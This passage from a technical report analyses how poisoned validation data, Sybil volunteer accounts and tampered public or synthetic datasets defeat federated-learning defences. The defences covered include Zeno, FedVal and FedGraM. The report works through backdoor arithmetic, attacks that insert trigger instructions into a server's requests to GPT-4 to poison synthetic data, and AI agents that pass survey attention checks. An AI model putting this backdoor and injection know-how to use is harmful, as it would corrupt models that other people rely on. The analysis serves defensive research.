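Here x is the current model, γ is the learning rate, and f is the average loss on a small batch of validation examples. The first two terms give how much the gradient would reduce the loss, and the last term, weighted by ρ, penalizes large gradients. The server discards the b lowest-scoring gradients and averages the others. In a test with 20 machines, training still made progress when 12 of them computed their gradients from wrong labels. The server used four validation examples per round, but a single example was also workable.

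Such small batches are risky if the pool they come from is poisoned. When 1% of the pool carries a trigger, about 4% of batches of four contain a poisoned example, which is then a quarter of the data used to score each gradient. In the other 96% of rounds, the server can hardly distinguish a model with 90% accuracy from one with 89% using four clean examples. Zeno draws each batch after the gradients arrive so that a faulty machine cannot tailor its gradient to the batch. This does not stop an attacker who planted the trigger in the pool, because the same malicious gradient scores higher whenever the batch contains the trigger.

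Zeno's convergence proof assumes that the loss on the batch equals the true loss on average. Poisoning breaks this assumption, as it does the one behind FLTrust's theorem. *Bant*, by Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues, points out a separate flaw in Zeno's proof. The proof treats the batch as independent of the new model, although the server used that batch to choose the gradients that produced the model.

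Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Zeno++*, adapted the method to servers that process each gradient as it arrives. Such a server has nothing to rank a gradient against, so it needs a fixed threshold. It computes v, the gradient of the loss on its validation data, rescales the incoming gradient u to the same length, and accepts it if

γ(v · u) − ρ‖u‖² ≥ −γτ

where τ is a tolerance that the operator sets. With the values used in the experiments (γ = 0.1, ρ = 0.002, τ = 0.1), this is equivalent to requiring

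cos θ ≥ 0.02 − 0.1/‖v‖²

where θ is the angle between u and v. A poisoned example moves v much as it moves the reference update in FLTrust, and enough poison reverses the test. A smaller amount can shorten v, which lowers the bar. Once the length of v falls below about 0.31, the right-hand side is less than −1 and every gradient passes, whatever its direction. The rescaling keeps each accepted step short, but a malicious machine can send many of them.

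Operators would have trouble noticing a change in rejections because Zeno++ rejects many correct gradients even with clean validation data. In experiments with 2,500 clean validation images, it rejected most harmful gradients but also about half of the correct ones.

### Splitting or weighting clients by loss

Fang's rules and Zeno require the operator to decide in advance how many updates to discard. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that avoids this choice. The server measures the loss of every client's model and divides the clients into two groups with a standard clustering method, starting from the lowest and highest losses. It then averages the models in the low-loss group. When five of ten clients flipped labels, the method was 98.4% accurate on handwritten digits, compared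 with 36.7% for plain averaging.

One poisoned example can reverse this division. Suppose the honest models have clean losses between 0.29 and 0.31, and a backdoored model has a loss of 0.31. On clean data, the backdoored model falls in the high-loss group. If one example in 100 carries the trigger and the honest models again have a loss of 6.9 on it, their average losses rise to between 0.36 and 0.38, while the backdoored model's stays at 0.31. The backdoored model is then the only one in the low-loss group and becomes the next global model.

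The theoretical argument for the method also explains how its protection fails. If the server's loss is within δ of the true loss for every possible model and the server keeps only the best-scoring model, that model's true loss is at most 2δ above the honest clients' average. The factor of 2 arises because both the selected model's loss and the honest models' losses can be off by δ. With clean data, δ shrinks as the dataset grows, but a contamination rate of ε shifts the server's loss for a given model by ε times the difference between its losses on poisoned and clean examples, regardless of dataset size. In the example, this error is about 0.066 for an honest model, while the backdoored model trails the average honest model by only 0.01.

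Valadi, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *FedVal*, weight the updates instead of splitting the clients into two groups. Each client gets a score that adds up its results over the classes:

S = Σₖ [max(1, (L̄ₖ/L̄)^s₂) · s₁(L̄ₖ − Lₖ)/MADₖ + C·s₁]

Lₖ is the loss of the client's model on class k, L̄ₖ is the average of this loss over all clients, and L̄ is the average over the whole validation dataset. The first factor gives more weight to classes that the clients handle badly, to help rare classes. The middle part rewards a client for doing better than the others on a class, and MADₖ adjusts for how widely the losses vary. C·s₁ gives every client a baseline.

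This factor also gives poisoned classes more weight. Suppose each of ten classes has ten validation images with an average loss of 0.3, and nearly all clients are honest. The attacker replaces one image of a 7 with a 2 labeled as a 7, on which honest models have a loss of 6.9. The average loss on the 7s rises to 0.96, about 2.6 times the overall average. With s₂ at its starting value of 3, the 7s then count 18 times as much as any other class. This favors a client that has learned the false label, although the adjustment for the spread of losses limits its advantage. In every round, the server tries several values of s₂ and keeps the one with the lowest loss on the same validation dataset, so the poison also affects this choice.

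Bant weights each update by how much it lowers the loss on the server's data, gives no weight to updates that raise the loss, and blends the result with the client's earlier weights. Molodtsov and colleagues chose this design partly because methods that discard clients are sensitive to the choice of threshold. Late in training, however, an honest update might lower the average loss by only 0.002. If one in 100 of the server's examples is poisoned, an update that lowers the loss on the poisoned examples by 1 and leaves the clean losses unchanged lowers the average by 0.01, so it gets five times the weight. If 20 of 100 clients sent such updates and the rest sent honest ones, those 20 would get 56% of the total weight before blending.

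### FedGraM and its ten images

*FedGraM* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses just one example per class, or ten images for a ten-class task. The server feeds the images to a client's model and records their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each image in the model before it assigns a class. The server computes the cosine similarity between every pair of embeddings and arranges the results in a table called a Gram matrix. The norm of this matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A good model represents different classes differently, which keeps the similarities and the norm low. The server removes the 30% of models with the highest norms and averages the rest.

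The operator uses the labels only to assemble the dataset, and they play no part in the calculation. If an attacker supplies a 2 labeled as a 7, the server ends up with two 2s and no 7. A good model gives the two 2s similar embeddings, which raises the norm. The norm is √10, or 3.16, for ten perfectly separated images, and √12, or 3.46, if two of the ten embeddings are identical. A model too poor to recognize that both images show a 2 avoids this penalty. If all ten images showed the same digit, the test would be reversed. A good model would score close to 10, and a model that scatters its embeddings at random would score close to 3.16.

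Wu and colleagues tested a related problem by leaving classes out of the server's dataset. With only 30% or 50% of the CIFAR-10 classes, FedGraM still withstood some attacks, but with incomplete datasets it failed against the MinSum attack on all three image collections tested. They also showed that clients can exploit the score even when the server's data are clean. Malicious clients that trained their models to scatter the embeddings reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 22%. Applying the trimmed mean to the remaining models brought it back to 72%.

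One of their suggestions is to have clients contribute the images, with "no specific quality requirements". In a dataset of ten images, a single false contribution contaminates 10% of the data.

### Random mistakes and aimed poison

Ordinary labeling mistakes are much less dangerous for these comparisons. Suppose 20% of the labels in a ten-class dataset are wrong and the errors are spread evenly over the other classes. The measured accuracy of the 90% model falls to 72.2% and that of the 89% model to 71.4%, so the gap narrows slightly but the order stays the same.

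Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, proved a more general result for centralized learning. A perfect classifier still gets the highest accuracy on mislabeled data if two conditions hold. First, the chance of a wrong label can depend only on an example's true class. Second, within each class, the true label must be more common than any single wrong label. As *LiLAW* (2025) explains, the second condition can hold even if more than half of the labels in a class are wrong, provided the mistakes are spread over many classes.

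The theorem is about the perfect classifier, so it does not guarantee that noisy labels will rank two imperfect classifiers correctly. Suppose annotators label 40% of the 2s as 7s. One model classifies 60% of the 2s correctly and labels the rest as 3s, while another classifies only half correctly and labels the rest as 7s. On the 2s, the better model matches 36% of the annotators' labels and the worse one matches 50%. Random noise therefore preserves the ranking reliably when it is spread evenly, but uneven noise can favor a model that makes the same mistakes as the annotators.

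An attacker can create this lopsidedness deliberately. A backdoor violates the theorem's first condition because the wrong label depends on the trigger as well as the true class. Relabeling six of every ten 2s as 7s violates the other condition by changing 6% of the labels in a balanced ten-class dataset. Operators therefore cannot conclude that a validation dataset tolerates even 1% poisoned data because it tolerates 20% random errors.

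### Honest clients with unusual data

Poisoned validation data can also cause the server to exclude honest clients. Clients whose data differ from everyone else's are the easiest to exclude, because few validation examples resemble their data.

Suppose one hospital has most of the cases of a rare disease, and the server's 100 validation images include two cases of it. The current model mistakes both for a common disease. The hospital's update corrects both errors but causes one new error among the other images, for a net gain of one correct answer. If the attacker relabels the two images as the common disease, the current model appears to be right about both. The same update now seems to cause three errors, and a defense that ranks updates by accuracy is likely to discard it.

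In one experiment by Valadi and colleagues, 70% of the clients had no examples of two of the ten classes. Under most of the methods they tested, accuracy on those two classes stayed close to zero. FedVal did much better because it gave more weight to the clients that had those classes, and loss-based rejection helped somewhat. The validation data in these tests were clean. If an attacker mislabeled the few validation examples of those classes, the same scoring would penalize the clients that FedVal is meant to help.

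### Accuracy reports based on the same data

An operator who also uses the validation dataset to report the model's accuracy may not see any damage. When 5% of the dataset is poisoned, the honest model from the ranking example scores 85.5% and the backdoored model 89.6%. Reported accuracy rises by about four points, although accuracy on clean inputs has fallen by one point and the model now responds to the trigger. An operator who keeps the model from the best-scoring round would choose the backdoored one.

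Splitting the dataset does not solve this if both parts come from the same source. In the clustering experiments, Kritharakis and colleagues divided the server's test set into one part for scoring clients and another for measuring the global model, which keeps the selection itself from inflating the reported accuracy. But if an attacker had poisoned the test set before the split, both parts would probably contain the trigger.

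Accuracy on even a clean validation dataset can fail to reveal a targeted attack. In centralized experiments, *MetaPoison* (2020) trained 72 models at each of three levels of poisoning, and the validation accuracy curves looked the same at every level, ending at about 80%. To detect such an attack, the operator has to test for the specific behavior that the attacker planted, or at least measure accuracy on data from another source. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) takes the model that scores best on mislabeled validation data and compares its accuracy on a separate test set with the best test accuracy reached during training. The same comparison could help an operator who has data from another source.

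### Thresholds and very small datasets

The rule for turning scores into decisions affects what an attacker gains. If the server always removes a fixed number of updates, every malicious update that moves up the ranking pushes an honest one closer to removal. With a fixed threshold, poison can lower all honest scores at once, and training may stall because the server accepts nothing. A relative threshold avoids that, but malicious clients can move it. In loss-based clustering, even with clean validation data, an attacker could have one client send a useless model with an enormous loss. That model would form the high-loss group by itself, and the server would accept all other updates, including a subtle backdoor.

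Small datasets can stop crude attacks. Valadi and colleagues found that FedVal needed one clean example per class against an untargeted attack on CIFAR-10, but 75 examples, or 7.5 per class, when malicious clients relabeled horses as deer. This fits the ranking calculation, since a model that errs on one class scores closer to a clean model than one that errs everywhere. Even smaller differences in accuracy are hard to detect, even with clean data. Chen and colleagues' bound gives at most a 1% chance that accuracy measured on 1,000 examples overstates accuracy on the underlying data by more than 4.8 percentage points. For 100 examples, the margin is 15 points.

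The dataset's size also affects how likely it is to contain poison and how much effect the poison has. Suppose one in 1,000 examples at the source is poisoned and the operator picks at random. A dataset of ten has a 1% chance of containing any poison, but a single poisoned example would make up 10% of it. A dataset of 100 has a chance of almost 10%, and one poisoned example is enough for the backdoored model to match the honest one in accuracy. A dataset of 10,000 will almost certainly contain some poison, but only in about 0.1% of its examples. That is well below the 1% threshold for ranking by accuracy, though close to the 0.15% at which the ranking by loss changed. A larger dataset helps when the attacker can poison only a small, fixed share of the source, but much less if the attacker can add more examples as the dataset grows.

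## False volunteers in opt-in data collection

An operator whose staff cannot produce representative data can ask users for it. The app shows a request, users who agree share a few examples from their phones, and the server adds them to its trusted dataset. The Gboard researchers used opt-in logs for their server-side training, and the FedGraM paper suggests that clients contribute the validation images. These data come from real use, so they should resemble the clients' data more closely than anything employees type.

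A user who agrees to share data for the server's trusted dataset may not be honest. Attackers have a strong reason to volunteer, while most honest users have little, so attackers are likely to make up a larger share of volunteers than of the whole user base. Having the app pick the examples helps little, because an attacker can fill the phone with poisoned ones beforehand.

### One attacker with many accounts

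An attacker can also volunteer many times under different identities. Douceur (2002) named this kind of attack in *The Sybil Attack*, a paper about peer-to-peer networks. These networks protect data by keeping copies on several computers, but the copies offer no protection if one person secretly runs all of those computers. Douceur argued that, except under unrealistic assumptions, such attacks are always possible without a central authority that vouches for identities.

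A federated server can act as that authority, but it still needs a way to tell whether two accounts belong to two people. Douceur proved that several obvious methods fail. If the server requires proof of some resource, such as computing power, for every account, an attacker with 50 times the resources of the weakest honest user can support 50 accounts. If it checks the accounts one after another, the attacker can reuse the same resources each time and create any number of accounts. If a new account only needs three existing users to vouch for it, an attacker with three accounts can admit as many more as they like.

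### How volunteering magnifies a small attacker

Suppose a federation has 1,000,000 honest users and 0.1% of them volunteer, which gives 1,000 honest volunteers. An attacker has 50 accounts, and all of them volunteer. These accounts are 0.005% of the federation but 50 out of 1,050 volunteers, or 4.8%. In general, if N honest users volunteer at rate r and all m of the attacker's accounts do, the attacker's share of the volunteers is

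m/(m + rN)

The attacker's share grows as the rate r falls. If the server picks 100 volunteers at random and takes one example from each, it will get about five of the attacker's examples on average and has about a 99% chance of getting at least one. Five poisoned examples in 100 are more than enough, under the earlier calculations, to push a backdoored model to the top of an accuracy ranking.

That calculation assumes one example per account. Suppose instead that the server accepts any number of examples per account, honest volunteers send five each, and the server draws 100 examples from the pool of everything it has received. If each of the attacker's accounts sends 100 examples, the attacker supplies 5,000 of the 10,000 in the pool. If each sends 1,000, which a script can easily do, the attacker's share is 91%. A single account could supply half of the pool by sending 5,000 examples.

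### Fake clients in federated learning

None of the studies of fake participants described here measured false volunteers in a trusted dataset. Research on fake clients in federated learning deals with model updates rather than submitted data. Studies of traffic maps and online surveys cover content that people submit, as a volunteer would, but in other settings. These studies are therefore evidence by analogy about how easily an attacker could run false volunteer accounts.

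Cao and Gong (2022), in *MPAF*, who had both worked on FLTrust, introduced the first attack on federated learning that relies only on fake clients. They point out that an attacker can run many copies of a phone on one computer with free emulator software, which is much cheaper than breaking into real users' phones. The fake clients have no data. They agree on a useless model w′, for instance one with random parameters, and in each round they send

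λ(w′ − wᵗ)

where wᵗ is the current global model and λ is a large number. This drags the global model toward the useless one. In a simulation with 1,000 genuine clients, adding ten fake ones reduced plain averaging to random guessing. With 100 fake clients, accuracy on shopping records fell by 32% even under the trimmed mean. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) treats this attack as the simplest of its kind, requiring the least knowledge and ability.

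Later fake-client attacks are more effective. In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024), fake clients pushed the model in the same random direction every round, so the effects added up instead of canceling out. The attack broke eight defenses, including FLTrust, without knowledge of the honest clients' data or the defense in use.

These attacks depend on clients being free to send any update. Someone who volunteers an example cannot multiply it by a million, so the damage figures do not apply to trusted data. Fake accounts are still easy to create, though, unless the operator checks volunteers more strictly than clients.

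Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argue that researchers exaggerate the threat from malicious clients. The common assumption that 25% of clients are malicious would mean 250 million phones for an app with a billion installations. They consider 0.01% realistic for an attacker who controls the devices completely, and 0.1% for one who can only change the data on them. At these levels, even plain averaging was fairly robust in their experiments. With 0.1% of clients training on poisoned data, the model's accuracy at recognizing handwritten characters fell only from 83.4% to 81.4%. They assume that the operator has adequate protection against Sybil attacks.

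Their argument is persuasive for model updates, but opt-in collection undermines it. In a federation of a million users, 0.01% is 100 accounts, twice as many as in the example above. If all 100 volunteered alongside 1,000 honest users, they would make up 9% of the volunteers. At 0.1%, the attacker's 1,000 accounts would be half of the volunteers. A share of clients that does little harm in ordinary training could therefore control much of the data that the server uses to evaluate other clients' updates.

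### Virtual cars and automated survey takers

In *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services* (2015), Wang, Wang and colleagues attacked Waze, a navigation app that estimates traffic from its users' phones. A simple script registered 1,000 accounts in a day. The newest version of the app required confirmation by text message, but attackers could avoid this by using an older version of its interface or disposable phone numbers. A laptop could run only ten emulated phones at once, so the researchers worked out how the app communicated with its server and wrote a small program to imitate it. One ordinary server then ran 1,000 virtual cars using 2% of its processor capacity. These cars drove slowly along an empty Texas highway at night and created a traffic jam on the map that lasted the whole hour of the test.

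If sign-up were as easy in the federation described above, an attacker could register 1,000 false volunteers in a day, as many as there are honest ones. Waze may well have changed its checks since, but the case shows that a large company's popular app could accept a thousand false contributors from a single internet address.

A fake driver only has to send coordinates, but a fake volunteer may have to write plausible text, which AI has made much easier. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that answers surveys as a made-up person, remembers its earlier answers and types with plausible errors. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing one survey is far easier than keeping many accounts alive on a platform that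 tracks devices and behavior over time. One author works for Prolific, a survey platform, and another used to advise it, but the distinction is sound. A server faces the easier attack if it accepts data from any account instead of requiring a long account history.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tested how common AI agents are among survey respondents. They selected five tests that 2.4% of in-person participants failed and gave them to respondents on seven platforms. The failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on a service that recruits through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Some who failed may have been people who pasted in text or looked up answers. The researchers attribute the low rates on some platforms partly to enrollment procedures that seem to prevent anyone from launching many AI agents at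 once.

One program in the study, built with full knowledge of the tests, escaped detection every time, although its designer left out one of the five tests, which tells people from bots, to avoid breaking browser terms. The program cost $6.23 per survey and participants earned only $1, so Zhang and colleagues reasonably conclude that nobody would use it to make money. But someone who wants to poison a dataset doesn't need to profit from each response, and 50 submissions would cost about $312.

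### What checks on volunteers can achieve

A check on volunteers lowers the attacker's share only if it removes a larger fraction of false accounts than of honest ones. Suppose an attacker has 50 accounts alongside 1,000 honest volunteers, or 4.8% of the total, and the operator starts asking for passports. The attacker keeps ten accounts by recruiting ten people to volunteer under their own names, and loses the other 40. Honest volunteers drop to 200 because most people don't want to send a passport to an app. The attacker then has ten of 210 volunteers, which is still 4.8%.

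Limiting the number of examples each account can contribute is the easiest measure to implement, and it stops one account from flooding the pool. Shejwalkar and colleagues found a similar limit on the size of each client's dataset highly effective against poisoned client data. But if the limit is ten examples and honest volunteers send five on average, an attacker who always sends ten gets 9% of the pool instead of the 4.8% they would get by sending five. Drawing the same number of examples from every chosen account avoids this. Neither rule limits how many accounts an attacker can use.

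The operator can accept data only from accounts created before it announced the collection. This stops an attacker who registers accounts in response to the announcement, but not one who prepared accounts in advance or took over old ones. It also excludes new users, whose data may differ from that of established users.

With device attestation, a phone provides cryptographic evidence that it is a real device running the genuine app, which should stop emulators and scripts like those used against Waze. The attacker then needs real phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the price at about $25 each, so 50 would cost $1,250. They add that sending false model updates also requires breaking into the phone's software. A false volunteer can skip that step by using the unmodified app to type poisoned text or photograph a doctored sign. Attestation also shuts out honest users whose phones don't support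 it.

Wang and colleagues proposed a different device check for Waze. One phone broadcasts a random code over Wi-Fi, and another proves that it is nearby by reporting the code to the server. Real phones gradually build up a network of these encounters, while emulated phones can connect only to each other and to the few real phones their owner has. In driving tests, phones less than 80 meters apart read the code 98% of the time. A federated server using this check would learn which users had been near each other, which is a drawback in a system meant to protect privacy.

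**Identity checks.** *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes certification by a trusted authority as the only approach that could eliminate Sybil attacks. In practice, someone has to confirm by hand or in person that nobody gets two identities, and the authority must also find and cancel stolen ones. Even a perfect check establishes only who sent an example. *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* (Tchernichovski and Jacoby, 2026) notes that the people behind AI survey responses are real participants trying to earn a few dollars. In a pilot study described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of participants from Prolific, which checks identities, tried to copy or paste text on a page with an open question. Copying does not prove that they used AI, but it shows that verifying someone's identity reveals little about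 where their answer came from.

**Invitations by random draw.** The server can invite randomly chosen accounts instead of asking for volunteers. *Public opinion trends in American society* supports this for surveys, arguing that AI is a much greater threat when it can opt in than when researchers choose participants beforehand. But if only 0.1% of honest users accept and every attacker does, the attacker's share is 4.8%, the same as with an open call. The benefit comes from persuading more of the invited users to take part. The table shows the result if the server invites enough accounts for about 100 honest users to accept.

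| Honest users who accept | Accounts invited | Attacker's average share of examples | Chance of at least one attacker example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 4.8% | over 99% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.5% | 39% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.05% | 5% |
| 50% | 200 | 0.01% | 1% |

An operator who invites only 1,000 people can send them reminders or pay them, which would be impractical for a million. Payment is much riskier in an open call because it attracts fraud. *Flagged for Fraud* recounts a survey of people with ovarian cancer that drew 576 responses within seven hours of promotion on social media. Of the 271 respondents who claimed to be eligible, the researchers judged 94.5% fraudulent and the rest suspicious. In *Social Media Recruitment in Indigenous and Native American Populations*, a $30 gift card led to so many fake entries that the team discarded 884 responses, or 73%. Replacing the card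 with a raffle did not stop the fraud. Giving each person a single-use link improved the data, but staff had to send every link by hand, and recruitment suffered.

Random invitations still favor an attacker with many accounts. With 50,000 fake accounts among a million honest ones, the attacker would supply a third of the examples if every fake account accepted but only 10% of honest users did.

**Delayed use.** The server can hold submissions for some months and delete those from accounts that the operator closes for abuse in the meantime. If the operator closes half of the remaining fake accounts every month, about six of the 50 are left after three months. They make up 0.6% of the volunteers, and a draw of 100 still has a 47% chance of including at least one. Waiting does not remove submissions from accounts that never arouse suspicion. It also makes the data older and requires the server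 to store personal data for longer.

### Looking for accounts that act alike

An operator could also look for signs that several accounts are working together. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh developed FoolsGold, a defense that does this for model updates, in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018). They assumed that an attacker could get past any account verification. In their opening experiment, ten honest clients each held images of one digit, and two Sybil accounts held 1s labeled as 7s. The trained model classified 96% of 1s as 7s.

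FoolsGold adds up each client's past updates and computes the cosine similarity between every pair of totals. A client's weight is one minus its highest similarity to any other client, with adjustments that protect honest clients and sharpen the difference between high and low weights. Sybil accounts lose their influence because they pursue the same goal, so their totals point the same way. Honest clients hold different data, so their totals should differ. The method stopped an attack by 990 Sybil accounts against ten honest clients. It did worst against a single malicious client, because no other client was sending similar updates.

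This method adds up each participant's updates over many rounds to reduce random noise, but a volunteer who sends one photograph has no history to add up. Comparing images directly would also penalize ordinary examples, because honest people's pictures of a 2 look alike. It could also miss an attacker who puts the same trigger on 50 otherwise unrelated photographs.

To adapt the idea, the server would need to compare examples by their effects on the model rather than by their appearance. It could compute the update that each example would cause and look for accounts whose examples push the model in the same unusual direction. Images of 2s labeled as 7s should stand out this way once the model can recognize a 2. The server would also need a record of how honest volunteers' examples of each class normally affect the model, and that record would have to come from data the attacker had not touched.

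Attackers would have less freedom to disguise their updates from the server than they have against FoolsGold. Fung and colleagues describe how two Sybil accounts with the same malicious update a can disguise it by sending a + ζ and a − ζ, where ζ is random noise. If ζ is as long as a and at right angles to it, the similarity between the two updates is zero, yet they still add up to 2a. A volunteer can influence the update only through the content of the example, because the server computes the update itself. But the method would still be weak against a lone attacker, and one poisoned example in 100 can be enough to affect a validation dataset. It could also flag honest users who share an unusual kind of data, such as patients with the same rare disease. This adaptation is a proposal, and Fung and colleagues did not test FoolsGold on submitted examples.

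### DTrust and the value of an outside record

The closest published case to a trusted dataset supplied by volunteers comes from computer security. Ongun, Boboila and colleagues (2022), in *CELEST*, describe a federated system in which organizations jointly train a model to recognize malicious web traffic. Its defense against poisoning, DTrust, asks each participating organization to keep a small trusted dataset of its own. When a new global model arrives, the organization measures the model's loss L on this data and compares it with the lowest loss so far:

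(L − L_min)/L_min

If the result exceeds a threshold, the organization sends its dataset to the server and names the earlier model that worked best. The server first checks the dataset with threat-intelligence tools such as VirusTotal, a public service that collects security companies' verdicts on files and web addresses. It then confirms that the earlier model did well on the data and the current one does much worse. To find the cause, it rebuilds the global model without one client's update and measures the loss again. If the loss falls sharply, the server removes that client and reverses its contribution.

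In a test with 30 simulated clients, five of them malicious, the attack reduced the model's detection score from 0.93 to 0.11, where 1 is perfect, and DTrust restored it to 0.93. In two other scenarios, DTrust brought the score within 0.05 of the score from clean training. All of these attacks corrupted model updates. Ongun and colleagues did not test a malicious client that submits a false trusted dataset, so their results do not measure how well the check with outside tools works.

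That check should stop a client from passing off harmless traffic as malicious, because the tools would have no record of a threat. It is less likely to catch an attacker who submits traffic from its own new malware labeled as harmless, because the tools would have no record of that malware either. If an honest client then trains the global model to recognize the malware, the model's loss on the attacker's dataset rises. The server investigates, finds that leaving out the honest client brings the loss back down, and removes that client. This scenario is derived from the published steps, but such gaps in the record do occur. When the researchers looked up the 100 most suspicious items on each of two university networks, 10 on one and 14 on the other had an unknown status.

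Even a partial check like this is possible only because malware leaves traces that others can see. Attackers may use the same web address against many organizations, and security companies record it independently of whoever submits it to the server. The participants are also organizations rather than anonymous accounts, which makes Sybil attacks harder. Ongun and colleagues acknowledge that similar tools may not be available for tasks such as image classification.

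A photograph of someone's dog appears in no outside database, so the server has nothing to compare its label with, though the operator could check a picture of a road sign at a known location against street imagery. Typed text is even harder to check. In next-word prediction, the correct answer is whatever the user typed next, so no record could show that a volunteer's sentence is wrong. An attacker who wants the keyboard to suggest a certain product can submit grammatical, plausible sentences that mention it, and each would be a valid example of what a person might type.

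## Public datasets poisoned at the source or altered before download

An operator who doesn't want to depend on volunteers can use public data instead, but must then trust the people who made the dataset and anyone who could have altered it before the server downloaded it. Some federated systems already use public data in training, and experiments on those systems show the effects of poisoned server data.

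### Exchanging predictions on public data

In federated distillation, clients exchange predictions rather than model parameters. Each client trains a model on its private data, runs it on a public proxy dataset that every client receives, and sends the server its logits, the raw class scores before conversion into probabilities. The server averages the logits for each example, and the clients train their models to reproduce the averages. The clients can therefore learn from one another even if their models have different designs. They also send less data. For 10,000 public images and ten classes, a client sends 100,000 numbers, while a mid-sized image classifier has millions of parameters.

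*Logit Poisoning Attack in Distillation-based Federated Learning and its Countermeasures* (Yu, Zhu and Hu, 2024) presents an attack in which someone who controls clients poisons their predictions. Given an image of a 9, an honest client's model gives the highest score to "9" and a fairly high one to "7", and the other clients learn from these scores that the two digits look alike. The attacker rearranges the scores so that the least likely class gets the highest score and similar classes no longer have similar scores. The attacker then multiplies all the scores by a number greater than 1 to give them more influence on the average. Reversing the sign of every score would do less damage, because similar classes would still have similar scores.

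Yu and colleagues propose a defense that groups clients by their average predictions for each class, assumes the largest group is honest, and gives less weight to clients that differ from it. The defense requires malicious clients to be a minority. It would probably do nothing against an attacker who poisons the public data and controls no clients, because honest clients would all respond to the poisoned examples in much the same way.

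Poisoned public data can plant a backdoor only if models are trained on the false labels. Suppose a public image shows a dog with a trigger and is labeled "cat". Honest clients' models that were trained without the trigger still predict "dog", and so does their average, so exchanging predictions would not teach the clients' models the backdoor. But many of these systems also train models on the public labels, often to give all clients a common starting point, and that training can teach them the backdoor.

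*Unveiling Client Privacy Leakage from Public Dataset Usage in Federated Distillation* (2025) shows that a curious server can itself manipulate the public data so that a client's predictions reveal which classes the client holds and whether a particular example was in its training data. Clients therefore also have reason to check where the public data came from.

### A backdoor from a compromised foundation model

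Suitable public data often don't exist, so some systems generate them with a foundation model, a large general-purpose model such as GPT-4. Li, Wu and Wang (2024), in *Foundation Models in Federated Learning*, tested an attack on this step in which the attacker adds instructions to the server's requests to the model. The instructions describe a trigger and a target class, give a few examples, and state what share of the output to poison. The attacker does this once and controls no clients.

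The server obtained 10,000 synthetic examples for each task, with news texts from GPT-4 and images from DALL-E. In every class except the target, 20% of the examples carried the trigger and the target's label. For a task with ten classes, this means 18% of the dataset was poisoned. The server trained an initial model on the synthetic data and sent it to the clients. In each of 50 rounds, clients trained on their own clean data and returned their parameters. The server averaged the parameters and trained the resulting model further on the synthetic data, with a weight of 80% on matching the clients' predictions and 20% on matching the labels.

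In one test, 100 clients trained a model to classify CIFAR-10 photographs, with ten taking part in each round. The final models assigned 96% of images with the trigger to the attacker's class, compared with 4% without an attack. Accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 66% to 64%. The backdoor succeeded 82% to 96% of the time across all the image tests and 71% to 79% of the time on news texts. A conventional attack, in which a malicious client sent amplified updates, succeeded less than 10% of the time when the server sampled from many clients and 20% to 64% of the time when a few clients took part in every round.

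The backdoor lasted because the server kept using the poisoned data. When the server used the data only for the initial model, training on clean client data gradually erased the backdoor, and the success rate fell to about 10%. When the server started from a clean model and used the poisoned data only in later rounds, the attack needed 40 rounds to reach an 80% success rate. This fits the argument about labels, since the server also trained on the labels in those rounds. It is harder to explain why raising the weight on the labels above 60% lowered the success rate from 85% to 65%, since the labels carry the poison.

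Li and colleagues tried seven existing defenses. The table gives the results for image tests in which all clients used the same model design.

| Defense | Backdoor success rate | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting the size of client updates | 46–96% | 1–13 |
| Limiting their size and adding random noise | 44–96% | 4–18 |
| Krum | 79–96% | 0–44 |
| ClipCluster, SignGuard and RFOUT (other filters on client updates) | 80–96% | 0–10 |
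| Pruning suspicious neurons from the finished model | 63–85% | 0–2 |

Pruning was the most consistent defense. The two methods that limit the size of updates did better on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, when the clients' data were uneven, but they did almost nothing in some tests. These results are unsurprising, because six of the defenses look for suspicious client updates and all the clients were honest. The researchers did not test a filter on the synthetic data or a defense with a root dataset, such as FLTrust. Their experiments directly measure what happens in federated learning when the server trains on poisoned data, but they do not show how such data would change trust scores.

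The attack also worked with less poisoned data, and its success rate exceeded 80% once more than 10% of each class was poisoned. A companion study by Li, Wu and Wang, *Unveiling Backdoor Risks Brought by Foundation Models in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, used a system in which the clients do exchange predictions, after training on the labeled synthetic data. On CIFAR-10, poisoning 5% of each class gave a success rate of about 75%. On text, poisoning 20% gave success rates ranging from 98% for movie reviews with 50 clients to 20% for news with five clients whose data were uneven. With five clients of different model designs, the conventional attack did better in all four text tests. But the researchers had helped it by adding correctly labeled examples with the trigger to the public data, so that the malicious client's predictions on them could influence the other clients.

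An attacker who can rewrite the server's requests already has considerable access. The companion study assumes an easier attack, in which the operator downloads a language model that an attacker has compromised. In both cases the attacker controls several percent of the data, far more than someone tampering with a large public dataset from outside would usually control.

### Split-view poisoning

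Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses, each with a label or caption, and users download the images from the original sites. Curators publish lists instead of the images partly because the images take up too much space (several hundred terabytes for the five billion entries in LAION-5B) and partly because of copyright and privacy.

The list stays the same after publication, but the websites can change. If a site's owner stops paying for its domain name, anyone can buy the name and control what the old addresses send to later downloaders. In this attack, called split-view poisoning, the server gets a different image from the one the curator saw. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues introduced the attack in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* and estimated its cost for ten datasets. They looked up every domain from two data centers, once in May and once in August 2022,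 treated a domain as expired if all four lookups failed, and checked whether a registrar offered it for sale.

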